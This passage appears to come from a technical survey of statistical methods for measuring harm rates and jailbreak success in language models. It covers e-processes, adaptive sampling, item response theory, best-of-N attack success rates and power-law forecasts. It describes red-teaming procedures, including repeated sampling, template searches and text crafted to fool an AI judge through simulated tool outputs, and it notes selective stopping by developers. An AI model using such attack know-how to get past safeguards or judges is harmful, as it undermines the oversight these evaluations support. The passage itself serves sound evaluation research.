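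The interval is least reliable when the tester stops at a result they like. Suppose a model's true harm rate is 10%, and its developer wants the whole interval to lie below 10%. If the developer checks the interval once, at a planned point, this happens about 2.5% of the time. If they check up to ten times and stop as soon as it happens, the chance rises to about 10%. Readers can't tell from the published interval which procedure the developer used.

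A confidence sequence solves this problem by giving an interval after each response, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate. The tester can therefore stop at any point for any reason. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) and CELEUS both use betting methods to build such sequences.

### Betting against a candidate rate

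Suppose a tester wants to know whether a pool's harm rate could be 5%. They start with a capital of 1 and bet against that value, drawing prompts uniformly at random. Each label multiplies the capital by

1 + 2 × (label − 0.05).

A harmful response multiplies the capital by 2.9, and a harmless one multiplies it by 0.9. If the rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the capital does not grow on average. If the rate is 20%, the average multiplier is 1.3. Four harmful responses among the first 15 would raise the capital to about 22.

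With fair bets, no stopping rule can raise the expected capital above 1. If a tester stops as soon as the capital reaches 20, the chance of getting there is at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would push the expected capital above 1. So a tester who rejects the 5% rate when the capital reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of rejecting it wrongly, no matter how often they check the results.

The capital is an e-process, a running score that starts at 1, never goes negative, and has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping point if the candidate rate is true. The tester can change the stake (2 in this example) from round to round, as long as they set it before seeing the next label.

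To get an interval, the tester runs a separate bet against each candidate rate from 0% to 100% and keeps the rates for which the bet's capital has never reached 20. This is called test inversion. The interval excludes the true rate only if the capital of the bet against it reaches 20, and the probability of that is at most 5%.

### How CELEUS chooses and scores prompts

*CELEUS* (2026) combines these bets with adaptive selection. Uniform sampling makes each label a fair basis for a bet. When the tester favours some prompts, the raw labels are biased, as the 40% share showed, and the bets would no longer be fair. CELEUS therefore bets on an unbiased signal much like the one above:

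signal = (known outcomes + guesses for the remaining prompts) / N + (new outcome − its guess) / (N × q_t(i)).

CELEUS draws prompts without replacement, so once a prompt's real outcome is known, it takes the place of the guessed one. The guesses come from a substitute that takes less compute, such as a smaller language model, and stay fixed throughout the test. The selection rule favours prompts whose guesses are likely to be badly wrong. In the main experiments, which used questions with a fixed set of answers, the selection score was highest where the tested model gave a different answer from the smaller model with high confidence.

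By default, CELEUS sets a floor that gives each remaining prompt at least 40% of the chance it would have in a uniform draw. Without a floor, dividing by q_t(i) could produce very large signals, and the tester would have to keep the stakes tiny to stop the capital from going negative. For the splits used earlier, the largest safe stake in Hsu and Shekhar's version of the bet against a candidate rate of 5.9% falls from 0.94 under uniform sampling to 0.22 when 80% of the draws go to the 100 suspects.

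Tests of CELEUS on three benchmarks stopped when the 95% interval was 5 points wide in total. The numbers are median counts of samples evaluated across six pairs of models.

| Benchmark | Samples in the pool | Standard e-process | CELEUS without guesses or selection | Full CELEUS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
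| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

Full CELEUS needs 54% to 62% fewer samples than the standard e-process. Between 62% and 82% of that saving remains when CELEUS draws uniformly and makes no guesses, so better scoring of a random sample contributed more than selection did.

A tester who only wants an interval 5 points wide can fix a random sample of about 1,540 prompts in advance, which is enough for any harm rate under the normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need that approximation and requires 2,952 prompts, still fewer than the CELEUS median on all three benchmarks. The savings from CELEUS are therefore relative to another method that allows stopping at any time. CELEUS is worth the extra prompts when the stopping point is uncertain, for example when a tester wants to stop as soon as a model is clearly above or below some limit.

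The main experiments computed the tested model's outputs on the whole pool in advance, and their selection rules used those outputs. The method therefore saves labels but not model calls. It suits a safety test in which expert judgments cost much more than responses, but it doesn't help much if generating the responses is the main cost.

One experiment came closer to a harm test by scoring the toxicity of continuations that a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote for 99,442 prompts. The average score was 4.7%. CELEUS needed a median of 529 evaluations, against 745.5 for the standard method. However, the floor was chosen after five values had been tried on the same pool, and *CELEUS* acknowledges that this may favour the method.

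### The coverage failure in Cer-Eval

CELEUS was designed partly to address a gap in Cer-Eval, an earlier method by Wang, Li and colleagues. Cer-Eval divides the pool into groups of similar prompts and draws the next prompt from the group that contributes most to the uncertainty. If the model behaves almost identically on every prompt in a group, a few draws are enough to estimate its performance on that group. On three benchmarks with GPT-4o, Cer-Eval used 20% to 40% fewer test points than a full evaluation.

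The proof behind Cer-Eval's intervals treats the groups as fixed. The practical algorithm redraws the groups using the labels collected so far, then calculates the intervals from the same labels. Prompts can end up in the same group because their labels happened to agree, so a group may look more uniform than it is.

In a simulation in *CELEUS*, Cer-Eval's nominal 95% interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time when the test stopped. Intervals from the methods based on e-processes missed it between 2.1% and 3.0% of the time. The result shows that a guarantee for fixed groups doesn't carry over to groups learned from the data. The simulation was built to expose this weakness, so 16.1% isn't an estimate of how often Cer-Eval fails in ordinary use.

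### When responses are random

CELEUS assumes that each sample has one fixed outcome, but a language model's response to the same harmful request usually varies. If the tester generates one response to each prompt and has the judge label a selection of them, the CELEUS interval covers the observed share S that labeling every response would give. It doesn't directly cover the fixed-set rate F.

With one response to each of the 1,000 prompts, S estimates F with a margin of error of 1.1 points, as before. A tester who wants an interval for F can either allow for this extra error or generate a fresh response at every draw and let prompts repeat.

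Hsu and Shekhar take the second approach. They treat each outcome as a random draw with its own probability and bet on the average of those probabilities, which is F in a harm test. Each bet is fair only if the response is new. If a prompt comes up twice and the tester reuses the old response, the expected value of that response is no longer p_i, because the outcome is already known.

### From the pool to the population

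The CELEUS interval for the pool relies only on the randomness of the tester's own selection, so it needs no assumption about where the prompts came from. An interval for the population rate μ must also account for the difference between the pool's rate and μ, so CELEUS divides its 5% error allowance between these two sources of error. By default, the pool interval may miss the pool's rate up to 2.5% of the time, and the pool's rate may differ from μ by more than a stated correction up to 2.5% of the time. The final interval can miss μ only if at least one of these errors occurs, so its chance of missing is at most 5%.

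The correction comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For labels of 0 or 1 and an error allowance of α₂, it is

√(ln(2/α₂) / (2N)).

The tester adds this amount to both ends of the pool interval.

| Prompts in the pool | Added to each side when α₂ = 2.5% |
| --- | --- |
| 500 | 6.6 points |
| 5,000 | 2.1 points |
| 50,000 | 0.7 points |

The correction depends on the size of the whole pool, so judging more of the same 500 prompts never reduces it. An interval for μ with a total width of 5 points requires a pool of at least about 3,500 prompts, even if the tester judges every one.

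Much of the 6.6 points comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for any harm rate. If the rate were known to be near 5.9%, the normal approximation would give a correction of about 2.4 points for a pool of 500. Skalnes and Oberst use that approximation and add the variances of the two steps instead of their margins, which gives a narrower interval with a weaker guarantee.

If the prompts are independent draws from the population and each gets one response, then the labels are independent draws with mean μ. The correction therefore already accounts for randomness in both the prompts and the responses.

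The second step fails if the prompts aren't a random sample from the population, and no method of sampling within the pool can fix that. *CELEUS* advises treating the pool interval as the natural result for a curated benchmark. The second step also requires that the model was fixed before anyone drew the pool, so it fails for a model that its developer has since tuned on those prompts.

### Other sampling designs

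Several other designs published in 2026 differ in what they estimate and in how much freedom they leave the tester.

| Design | What the interval covers | When the tester may stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | rate over a fixed bank | at a budget set in advance |
| Skalnes and Oberst | value for a population the pool was drawn from | at a budget set in advance |
| *CELEUS* | rate over a pool, or in its population | at any time |
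| Hsu and Shekhar | average probability over a fixed bank | at any time |
| Hait | average over categories with chosen weights | at any time |

If a design decides whether to include each prompt by a separate weighted coin toss, the number of prompts selected is random. With the 80 + 20 probabilities, a tester who planned to send 100 prompts could easily end up with 90 or 110. Skalnes and Oberst instead use conditional Poisson sampling, which in effect repeats the whole set of tosses until exactly 100 prompts are selected. They prove that, for large samples, its variance is never higher than that of the separate tosses. They warn that a simple random sample can do better than either method if the predictions guiding the selection are very bad.

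Hsu and Shekhar reached a similar conclusion by experiment. They compared uniform sampling with rules that chose the next question to make the bets grow as fast as possible. No rule was best on every synthetic dataset, and uniform sampling was competitive throughout, so a tester without good predictions loses little by drawing uniformly. With one kind of bet, the growth-maximizing rule did much worse than uniform sampling even when it used the true probabilities, because it gave some questions too small a chance of selection.

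In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) considers prompts that fall into categories, such as types of harm or languages. The tester first states how much each category counts in the final average, and can then sample the categories in other proportions and reweight the results. Every category that counts must have a positive chance of selection. If only the overall average matters, the simplest approach is to sample in the stated proportions, which makes all the weights equal to 1.

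In Hait's simplest case, with J equally important categories, building the overall interval from separate category intervals makes it at least √J times as wide, or more than three times as wide for ten types of harm. The tester should therefore decide before sampling whether a claim about each type is necessary. Hait's analysis concerns the gap between two systems, but the weighting works the same way for one system's harm rate.

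### Letting a model of difficulty do the correction

All these designs use known selection probabilities. Item response theory, developed for educational tests, instead uses a statistical model of how hard each question is. Computerised exams use it to give a student harder questions after right answers and easier ones after wrong answers. Two students can answer entirely different questions and still receive comparable scores.

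Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply this to language models. The chance that a model with ability θ answers question j correctly is

P_j(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ − b_j))),

where b_j is the question's difficulty and a_j is its discrimination, which determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Hofmann and colleagues first estimate a_j and b_j from the results of 102 existing models. When they test a new model, they hold those values fixed and estimate only θ. The next question is the one with the greatest Fisher information, a_j² × P_j(1 − P_j), which measures how much an answer would narrow down θ. Among questions with the same discrimination, this favours the ones that the model would answer correctly about half the time.

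There are no selection probabilities in this procedure, and the choice of questions obviously depends on earlier answers. To see why this is allowed, write out the probability of the whole test record:

Π (chance of choosing question i_t, given the record so far) × (chance of answer Y_t, given θ and question i_t).

The likelihood is this expression viewed as a function of θ. If testers choose questions using only the recorded answers, the first factor is the same for every value of θ, so it doesn't affect which θ fits best. A stopping rule that uses only the record doesn't affect this either.

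The raw share of 40% was wrong because it treated strong and weak prompts as interchangeable. The item response model doesn't need to reweight them because it already includes a difficulty for each prompt. The argument shows only that the likelihood is the same as it would be for prompts fixed in advance. It doesn't guarantee that an interval will have 95% coverage over repetitions of the study. It also doesn't apply if a tester picks prompts using knowledge of the model that isn't in the record, since that choice may itself carry information about θ.

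On MMLU, a capability test, Hofmann and colleagues' method gave more valid and more stable scores than random selection did with fifty times as many questions. Using two pairs of benchmarks, each pair testing the same ability, they also measured how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on the other. With ten questions per benchmark, the average error was 10.1 places for their method and 20.0 for accuracy on random questions. With 500 questions, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1. Their method can also stop the test once the standard error of θ is small enough, which took about 20 questions early in one model's training and more than 80 midway through.

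To get a harm rate from such a model, the tester has to convert θ back into probabilities. If "success" means refusing, every prompt has a discrimination of 1, and the reference model has θ = 0, then the suspects in the 1,000-prompt pool have a difficulty of 0 and the others −4.6. If a new model refuses 73% of the suspects, its θ is 1, which implies a harm probability of 0.4% on the other 900 prompts and a pool rate of 3.0%.

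The tester can reach this answer without sending any of the 900 prompts. But if the new model has an unusual weakness that makes it comply with 90 of them every time, the true rate is about 12%. No interval for θ calculated from the suspects would reveal the error, but weighted sampling eventually would, because every prompt keeps some chance of selection.

The method therefore depends on the same prompts being hard for the new model as for the earlier ones. It also assumes that a single ability explains any correlation between responses, and that the difficulties are known exactly, although they are estimates. Hofmann and colleagues warn that the calibration goes out of date. Questions that no earlier model could answer all get the same maximum difficulty, so the scale can't separate models that are better than all the earlier ones. These assumptions seem more doubtful for harm than for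 academic ability, because a developer can patch one kind of jailbreak and leave a seemingly milder one untouched.

### Prompts invented during the test

An item response model can include prompts that didn't exist when the test began. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, call their version Dynamic Boundary Evaluation and apply it to refusals of harmful requests, among other behaviours. They calibrate the prompts on nine models, with 40 responses from each model to each prompt, using a simpler formula that gives every prompt the same discrimination.

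A new model first answers prompts from this calibrated bank. If its ability falls outside the panel's range, a search program writes new prompts that the model refuses about half the time. The nine panel models then answer those prompts, which gives each new prompt a difficulty on the existing scale.

This does what weighting can't, but it has to rely more heavily on the panel. Before calibration, Wang, Yu and Zhang keep only the prompts that at least one panel model refused between 20% and 80% of the time. This removes the prompts that all nine models reliably refuse, including any on which only a new model would be weak.

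The search might rediscover such a prompt, but the panel would then rate it as very easy, and the new model's failure on it would also lower the model's estimated ability on every other prompt. The search also selects prompts based on the new model's responses, so the model's score on those prompts should come from fresh draws of its responses.

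## Can the attack procedure be the thing measured?

A tester who invents prompts during a test can't give them known selection probabilities, but can still get a valid harm rate by counting goals instead of prompts. The tester draws a sample of goals, which are harmful requests an attacker might want fulfilled, and runs the same attack procedure on each. The result for each goal is whether the procedure got a harmful response within its budget. The share of goals on which it succeeded estimates the chance that it would succeed on a new goal. The procedure can adapt freely while it works on a goal, because that adaptation is part of what the tester is measuring.

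### From prompts to goals

Let r(g) be the chance that a fresh run of the procedure on goal g succeeds. If G is a goal drawn from a stated distribution, such as the goal distribution of a threat model, the procedure rate is

θ = E[r(G)].

This has the same form as the population rate μ, with goals in place of prompts and whole runs in place of responses, so the earlier variance formulas still apply. Suppose the tester draws 100 goals at random and allows up to 20 attempts on each, stopping at the first success. If the procedure succeeds on 34 goals, the estimate is 34% with a margin of 9.3 points. The sample size is 100, even though the procedure sent more than 1,300 messages. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, likewise counts a multi-pass adaptive attack as one trial with its own fixed budget.

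Stopping at the first success biased the earlier estimate, making a prompt with a 10% success probability appear to have one of 26%. It doesn't bias the estimate here because the stopping rule is part of the procedure being measured. A procedure that sends that prompt up to 20 times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, and the share of runs that succeed is an unbiased estimate of that probability.

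The estimate of θ depends on four conditions.

- The tester chooses the goals without looking at the results. Adding more goals like the ones that are going well would raise the rate, and so would dropping the ones that are going badly.

- The tester fixes the procedure and its budget before the first goal that counts. This includes the program that writes the prompts, its instructions, the stopping rule and any judge that guides the search. Goals used to develop the procedure can't also count towards its score.

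- The procedure starts afresh on every goal and keeps no memory of the others.

- The tester allows for the procedure's own randomness. With one run per goal, the margin above already includes it, since each result reflects both the choice of goal and the luck of the run. Separating the two, or getting an interval for the listed goals alone, takes at least two runs per goal.

The tester must also account for every run. If 20 of the 66 unsuccessful runs had crashed and the tester had dropped them, the rate would have been 34 out of 80, or 42.5%. *Cortex* excludes incomplete sets of runs but lists them and says why, so that readers don't mistake the remainder for a complete result.

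These conditions are easier to meet with a program than with a person, because a person can't forget the previous goal. A tester could give each goal to a different person drawn at random from a stated pool. The procedure would then be "a red-teamer from this pool, given two hours".

θ describes only the attack procedure used, no matter who carries it out. If the rate is 34%, a more skilled attacker, or the same attacker with a larger budget, could still achieve a higher one.

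### When the procedure remembers earlier goals

Suppose an attack program records what worked and uses that record on later goals. In half of all campaigns it finds something useful almost immediately and then succeeds on 60% of goals. In the other half it never does, and succeeds on 10%. The average success rate over campaigns is 35%.

A single campaign of 100 goals will give a rate near 60% or near 10%. The usual margin is about 10 points in the first case and 6 in the second, so the interval almost never contains 35%. The interval is too narrow because its formula assumes the 100 results are independent, but one early discovery affects nearly all of them. The true standard error is about 25 points, and adding another 900 goals to the same campaign would hardly reduce it.

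If the tester wiped the notes after every goal, the results would be independent but would describe a weaker attacker. If real attackers keep notes, it makes more sense to count the whole campaign as one trial, as Kaur does, and to repeat it from scratch. Ten campaigns of 100 goals each, or 1,000 runs in total, would give a standard error of 8 points, which is larger than the 4.8 points from just 100 independent runs with the same average rate.

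Dependence matters less when the tester only wants a result for a planned set of runs. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers a fixed list of tasks with a planned number of runs on each, where a run can end at its first success or after K attempts. The target is the share of those runs that succeed, and the interval must cover it for any fixed list, even if the outcomes depend on one another. As with the CELEUS interval for a pool, the guarantee comes from the evaluator's own random choices and doesn't extend to new goals.

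### One response or the best of many

Resending an unchanged prompt is the simplest attack procedure, and its success rate depends heavily on the budget. If one response is harmful with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent responses is harmful is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p at 1%, the chance of at least one harmful response is 60% in 90 responses and 98% in 392. The model and the prompt are the same in all three cases, and each figure is correct for a different number of responses.

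A tester also cannot calculate the share of prompts that work at least once in many tries from the average success rate on one try. In the uniform set, where every prompt works one time in five, nearly every prompt works at least once in 49 tries. The all-or-nothing set has the same 20% average, but only 20% of its prompts work at least once in 49 tries.

In Chouldechova and colleagues' temperature experiment, the average success rate for a single response barely moved at most temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests had gained a small chance of success. A request whose chance of success per try rises from 0% to 5% adds little to the average, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 49 tries rises from 0% to 92%.

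A tester with n recorded responses to a prompt, c of them harmful, can estimate the rate for any smaller number k without collecting more data. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k responses that include at least one harmful response:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 harmful responses out of 49 and k = 10, this gives 37%. Putting the observed share of 2/49 into the earlier formula would give 34%, which is too low on average. *Cortex* uses the same estimator and notes that it is unbiased when the attempts are independent with the same probability.

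The estimator doesn't work for the separate attempts of an adaptive attack, because each attempt depends on the earlier ones. The tester can still count how many runs had succeeded by their fifth or tenth attempt, provided the procedure doesn't plan its early attempts around the total budget. This gives a success rate for every budget up to the one used. Projecting the rate to larger budgets requires further assumptions.

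Attempts can also differ in wording, so the tester has another choice to make about how to combine them. Suppose there are ten goals and five prompt templates, and each template always works on its own pair of goals.

| How the tester counts | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| One response per goal, using a random template | 20% |
| A goal counts if any of the five templates works on it | 100% |
| The best single template, applied to every goal | 20% |

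Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use "Top-1" for the second count and others use it for the third. They give formulas for six versions of the attack success rate in all. The versions also differ in whether the tester developed the templates on the goals used for scoring or on separate ones.

### A comparison of 0.89 with 0.31

One comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 0.89 for a new attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 0.31 for an established one, and concluded that the new attack was more effective.

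For the new attack, Huang and colleagues drew eight responses under each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge labelled it. For the established attack, they revised each prompt over 500 steps and drew one response to the final version. The new attack's 0.89 is therefore close to the chance that at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the established attack's 0.31 is the chance that a single response does. If responses succeeded independently and with the same probability for every request, a probability of 0.6% per response would be enough to produce the 0.89.

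This doesn't show that the established attack is better. It had 500 steps of optimisation, and nobody knows how it would have scored with 392 chances. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, which would count the established attack as successful if at least one of 392 prompts taken from its 500 intermediate prompts worked.

They also measured how often requests succeed without a jailbreak. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 jailbreaks, repeating each one unaltered 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% with a single response per request. Their best jailbreak scored 88% with about 50 attempts per request, and most of the others scored below 60%.

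The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the 5-point gap means little. Neither is a rate of serious harm, because the 160 requests are flawed. The temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high, and some of the successes may be incoherent text that the judge wrongly counted as harmful. Still, the weaker jailbreaks apparently did worse than repeating the unaltered request. A paper that reports the best of K attempts should therefore also report the rate for K attempts with the unaltered request, under the same settings and judge, so that readers can see how much the attack itself adds.

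Readers often can't make this correction themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define their success rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from the published code. Unless the researchers logged individual attempts, nobody can recalculate the rates.

### Rankings that depend on the budget

A larger budget doesn't help every attack equally, so changing the budget can change their ranking. Nguyen and colleagues showed this in October 2026 with two attacks on Vicuna 7B, using 50 goals and the judge that follows written criteria. One attack uses a fixed template, and the other revises its prompts based on the model's responses.

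| Budget | Fixed template | Revising attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original: one response for the template; five searches of up to five responses for the revising attack | 32% | 64% |
| Revised: five responses for the template; one search of up to five responses for the revising attack | 66% | 16% |

The revising attack went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50. With 50 goals and independent runs, the margin of error for each gap is at most about 19 points, so the choice of goals probably doesn't explain the reversal. But Nguyen and colleagues don't claim statistical significance, partly because they didn't repeat the full experiment.

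Making five attempts instead of one accounts for much of the change. If a single search had a 16% chance of success on every goal, at least one of five independent searches would succeed 58% of the time, close to the 64% observed. For the template, five independent responses with a 32% chance each would give 85% if all the goals were equally hard. The observed figure was 66%, which is consistent with some goals being much harder than others.

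Even the revised budgets equalize only the number of responses from the target model. The revising attack also makes calls to rewrite prompts and check for refusals. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several budgets, along with the number of searches and any calls to other models.

Changing the judge can also change how attacks rank. The translation attack described earlier ranked first of eight under the phrase-matching judge and the classifier, but last under the written criteria. No judge was always the strictest. The fixed-template attack scored zero on all three target models under the classifier but averaged 37% under the written criteria.

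If the judge also guides the search, the tester has to run the procedure again to find out how it would do under a new judge. Relabelling the old responses isn't enough, because the new judge's labels would have led the search to different prompts.

### One attack for every goal

Some procedures search for a single prompt template that works on many goals, and testers can easily overstate how well the chosen template works. Suppose they try 50 templates on the same 50 goals, and every template has a true success rate of 20%. If the results are independent, the best template will score about 33% on average. This is the winner's curse again, and the usual remedy is to score the chosen template on goals not used in the search.

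Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, study the same problem for developers who tune prompts to get better answers. A tuning program with budget B tries many configurations of a system on a development sample and returns one of them, a_B. What a developer wants to know is how well this whole rule performs:

θ(B) = E[score of a_B on a new item].

The average is over the development sample, the tuning program's randomness and the new item. In red-teaming, the configurations would be attack templates and the items would be goals.

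Their method, SIREN, begins after the search has finished. It first freezes a shortlist of configurations and takes a pool of M items that the search never used.

1. Split the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
2. Use the scoring half to give each configuration a weight, with higher weights for better scores.
3. Calculate the weighted average of the configurations' scores on the held-out half.
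4. Repeat with new splits, ten times in the main experiments, and average the results.

Each split uses one half to choose configurations and the other to evaluate them, so a lucky score in the first half does not improve a configuration's result in the second. The weight of configuration k is proportional to e^(s_k/τ), where s_k is its score on the scoring half and a smaller τ gives more weight to the highest-scoring configuration. For two configurations with scores of 60% and 40%, the weights are 88% and 12% when τ is 0.1, and 55% and 45% when τ is 1.

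The ten splits reuse the same items, so their results aren't independent and the spread between them doesn't give a valid standard error. SIREN instead uses a multiplier bootstrap. For each item i it calculates ψ_i, the item's approximate influence on the final estimate. An item has an influence when it is in the held-out half and contributes a score, and also when it is in the scoring half and shifts the weights. SIREN then draws an independent random number ζ_i for each item from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes

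simulated error = (1/M) × Σ ζ_i (ψ_i − average ψ).

Repeating this 2,000 times gives a distribution of simulated errors, and its spread gives the interval. This step does not require running the search again.

In simulations with 100 to 2,000 items, the nominal 95% intervals contained the target between 93.9% and 95.9% of the time. When two configurations were almost equally good, a version of the method that picked the leader in each split had coverage as low as 89.8%, because a small change in the data could switch the choice from one to the other. With gradual weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

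### What SIREN's experiments compare

Zhang and colleagues also tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, using eleven open-weight models, two tuning programs and four budgets. The usual practice of reporting the best configuration's score looked much worse than SIREN. For mathematics with random search, that score was 3.1 points too high on average, whereas SIREN's average error was close to zero.

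However, both errors are measured against the performance of SIREN's own weighted rule. These experiments used a τ of 1, which weights the configurations almost equally, so the target is close to the shortlist's average. In the two-configuration example, the target would be 51%, while the better configuration scores 60%. A developer who deploys the best configuration will usually do better than the target, even without luck.

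Zhang and colleagues make this point themselves. When they compared each method with the performance of its own rule on fresh data, the average absolute error was 0.22 points for the best configuration's score and 0.24 points for SIREN. Most of the apparent 3.1-point advantage therefore came from the difference between the two rules. Luck probably had little effect, since the shortlists had only 6 or 10 configurations and the evaluation pools had more than 1,100 questions. It would matter much more for a red team that picks the best of several hundred templates on 50 goals.

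An attacker would also use the best template rather than a nearly random one from the shortlist, so a red team that adopts SIREN should choose a much smaller τ. None of the experiments used safety data.

SIREN's guarantee is conditional on the completed search, because its interval allows for a new draw of items but treats the shortlist as fixed. A search with a different development sample or random seed would produce another shortlist, perhaps a much better or worse one. The interval therefore covers the performance of one shortlist under one weighting rule, which can differ from θ(B). Zhang and colleagues reran the tuning program to examine this variation, but they didn't establish that the two targets agree, and they leave fully open-ended search to future work.

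### Repeating the search

The direct way to include the search's randomness is to run the search many times, as Gros and Gleave (2026) did in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*. Their attack program searched for text that would make an AI judge give a favourable verdict to an answer that didn't deserve one. They tested whether judges are harder to fool when the answer arrives as the output of a simulated tool, a kind of message that models are supposed to trust less than a user's.

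Each search had seven rounds and tested its candidate texts on 20 items. Gros and Gleave then scored the most successful text on 60 other items. For every combination of judge, task and message format, they ran 18 independent searches, using three attacker models with six random seeds each.

When GPT-5.4 graded mathematics answers in the simplest format, the average success rate on the 60 new items was 28%, with a standard deviation of 36 points across searches. Some searches found a text that worked on nearly every item, and others found almost nothing. Treating the 18 searches as independent gives a margin of error of about 17 points. If Gros and Gleave had pooled the 1,080 verdicts and applied the binomial formula, the margin would have been 2.7 points, because the formula would have treated the 60 verdicts from each search as independent.

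They instead compared formats with a multi-level bootstrap, which resamples at more than one level of the design. For the same judge and task, the simulated tool raised the attack success rate by 32 points, with an interval from 13 to 50. Across the study, it made the judge easier to fool in 29 of 60 comparisons and harder in one, and the other 30 were inconclusive. Those results cover only three attacker models, too few to show how much results might differ with another attacker.

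A tester who repeats the search still has to decide how to combine the results. The average describes an attacker who runs one search and uses whatever it finds. For GPT-5.4 with the simulated tool, the average was 60%, but a quarter of the searches found texts that worked about 97% of the time or more. If a quarter of searches are that successful, an attacker who runs five independent searches and checks the results will have at least one such text 76% of the time.

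## Can a success rate be projected to many more attempts?

A tester who makes 100 attempts at each goal may want to know how many goals an attacker would achieve with 10,000 attempts at each. The earlier formula for groups of k responses gives an unbiased estimate for up to 100 attempts. The formula is undefined for more than 100, as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, so the tester has to project from the results of those 100.

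Suppose every attempt at goal i succeeds with the same probability p_i, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The probability that the goal is still unbroken after N attempts is then (1 − p_i)^N. The share of goals still unbroken falls as N grows, and how fast it falls in the long run depends on whether the goals are a fixed set or a population.

### The hardest goal in a fixed set

On a fixed set of n goals, the expected unbroken share is

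U_F(N) = (1/n) × Σ (1 − p_i)^N.

Each extra attempt multiplies goal i's term by 1 − p_i. The term for the hardest goal shrinks most slowly, so it eventually outweighs all the others. If that goal has probability p_min and no other goal is as hard, then for large N

U_F(N) ≈ (1/n) × (1 − p_min)^N.

The decline is exponential, at a rate set by a single goal. If some goals can never succeed, the share instead levels off at the fraction of the set that those goals make up.

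### A population with no hardest goal

In a population of goals, the share still unbroken after N attempts is U(N) = E[(1 − p)^N], where p is a goal's success probability per attempt. If the values of p extend down to zero, there is no hardest goal to dominate U(N) as N grows.

The usual model for such a population is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). A smaller α means that more goals have probabilities near zero. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the average probability is α/(α + β), or 9.1%.

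N failed attempts at a goal multiply the density by (1 − p)^N, which turns a Beta(α, β) into a Beta(α, β + N). The next attempt therefore succeeds on a fraction α/(α + β + N) of the goals that remain. The first attempt breaks 9.1% of the goals, but after 1,000 failures the next attempt breaks only 0.04% of the remainder. The rate falls because the easy goals have dropped out, not because any goal has become harder.

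Multiplying the chances of surviving each attempt gives

U(N) = Π (β + t)/(α + β + t), for t from 0 to N − 1,

which equals

[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N the second ratio is close to N^(−α), so

U(N) ≈ C × N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) = 1.69.

This is a power law, so every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4. The next table compares this population with a fixed set of three goals whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.05 and 0.001.

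| Attempts per goal | Unbroken, three fixed goals | Unbroken, Beta population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 53% | 59% |
| 100 | 30% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 10.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.0015% | 4.2% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 0.67% |

Up to 1,000 attempts the two columns are hard to tell apart, but by 10,000 they differ by a factor of nearly 3,000.

The power law doesn't depend on the exact Beta formula. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prove that, under mild conditions, the unbroken share declines as N^(−b) if and only if the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1). In the data they examined on 159 harmful requests, each request's chance of remaining unbroken fell exponentially, but for most models the average over requests followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where the average fell faster than any power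 law. Every request had succeeded within the sampling budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the decline.

A random sample from the Beta population follows the power law only up to a certain number of attempts. At one million attempts, 0.67% of 159 goals is about one goal, and roughly a third of random samples of that size would have no unbroken goals left. A sample of n goals stops following the power law when the expected number of unbroken goals, n × U(N), falls to about 1, near N = (C × n)^(1/α). For 159 goals, that is 1.2 million attempts. Doubling the number of goals multiplies this number of attempts by 2^2.5, or about 5.7.

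The power law also assumes that the attacker keeps pursuing the same goal. An attacker who picks a new goal at random each time has a 9.1% chance of success on every attempt, so the chance of 100 straight failures is 0.007% rather than 26%.

### From 100 attempts to 1,000

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned the Beta model into a forecasting method called SABER in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. The tester makes n attempts at each goal and counts the successes, k_i. SABER then finds the α and β that make these counts most likely under the Beta-binomial formula,

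Pr(k successes) = C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β),

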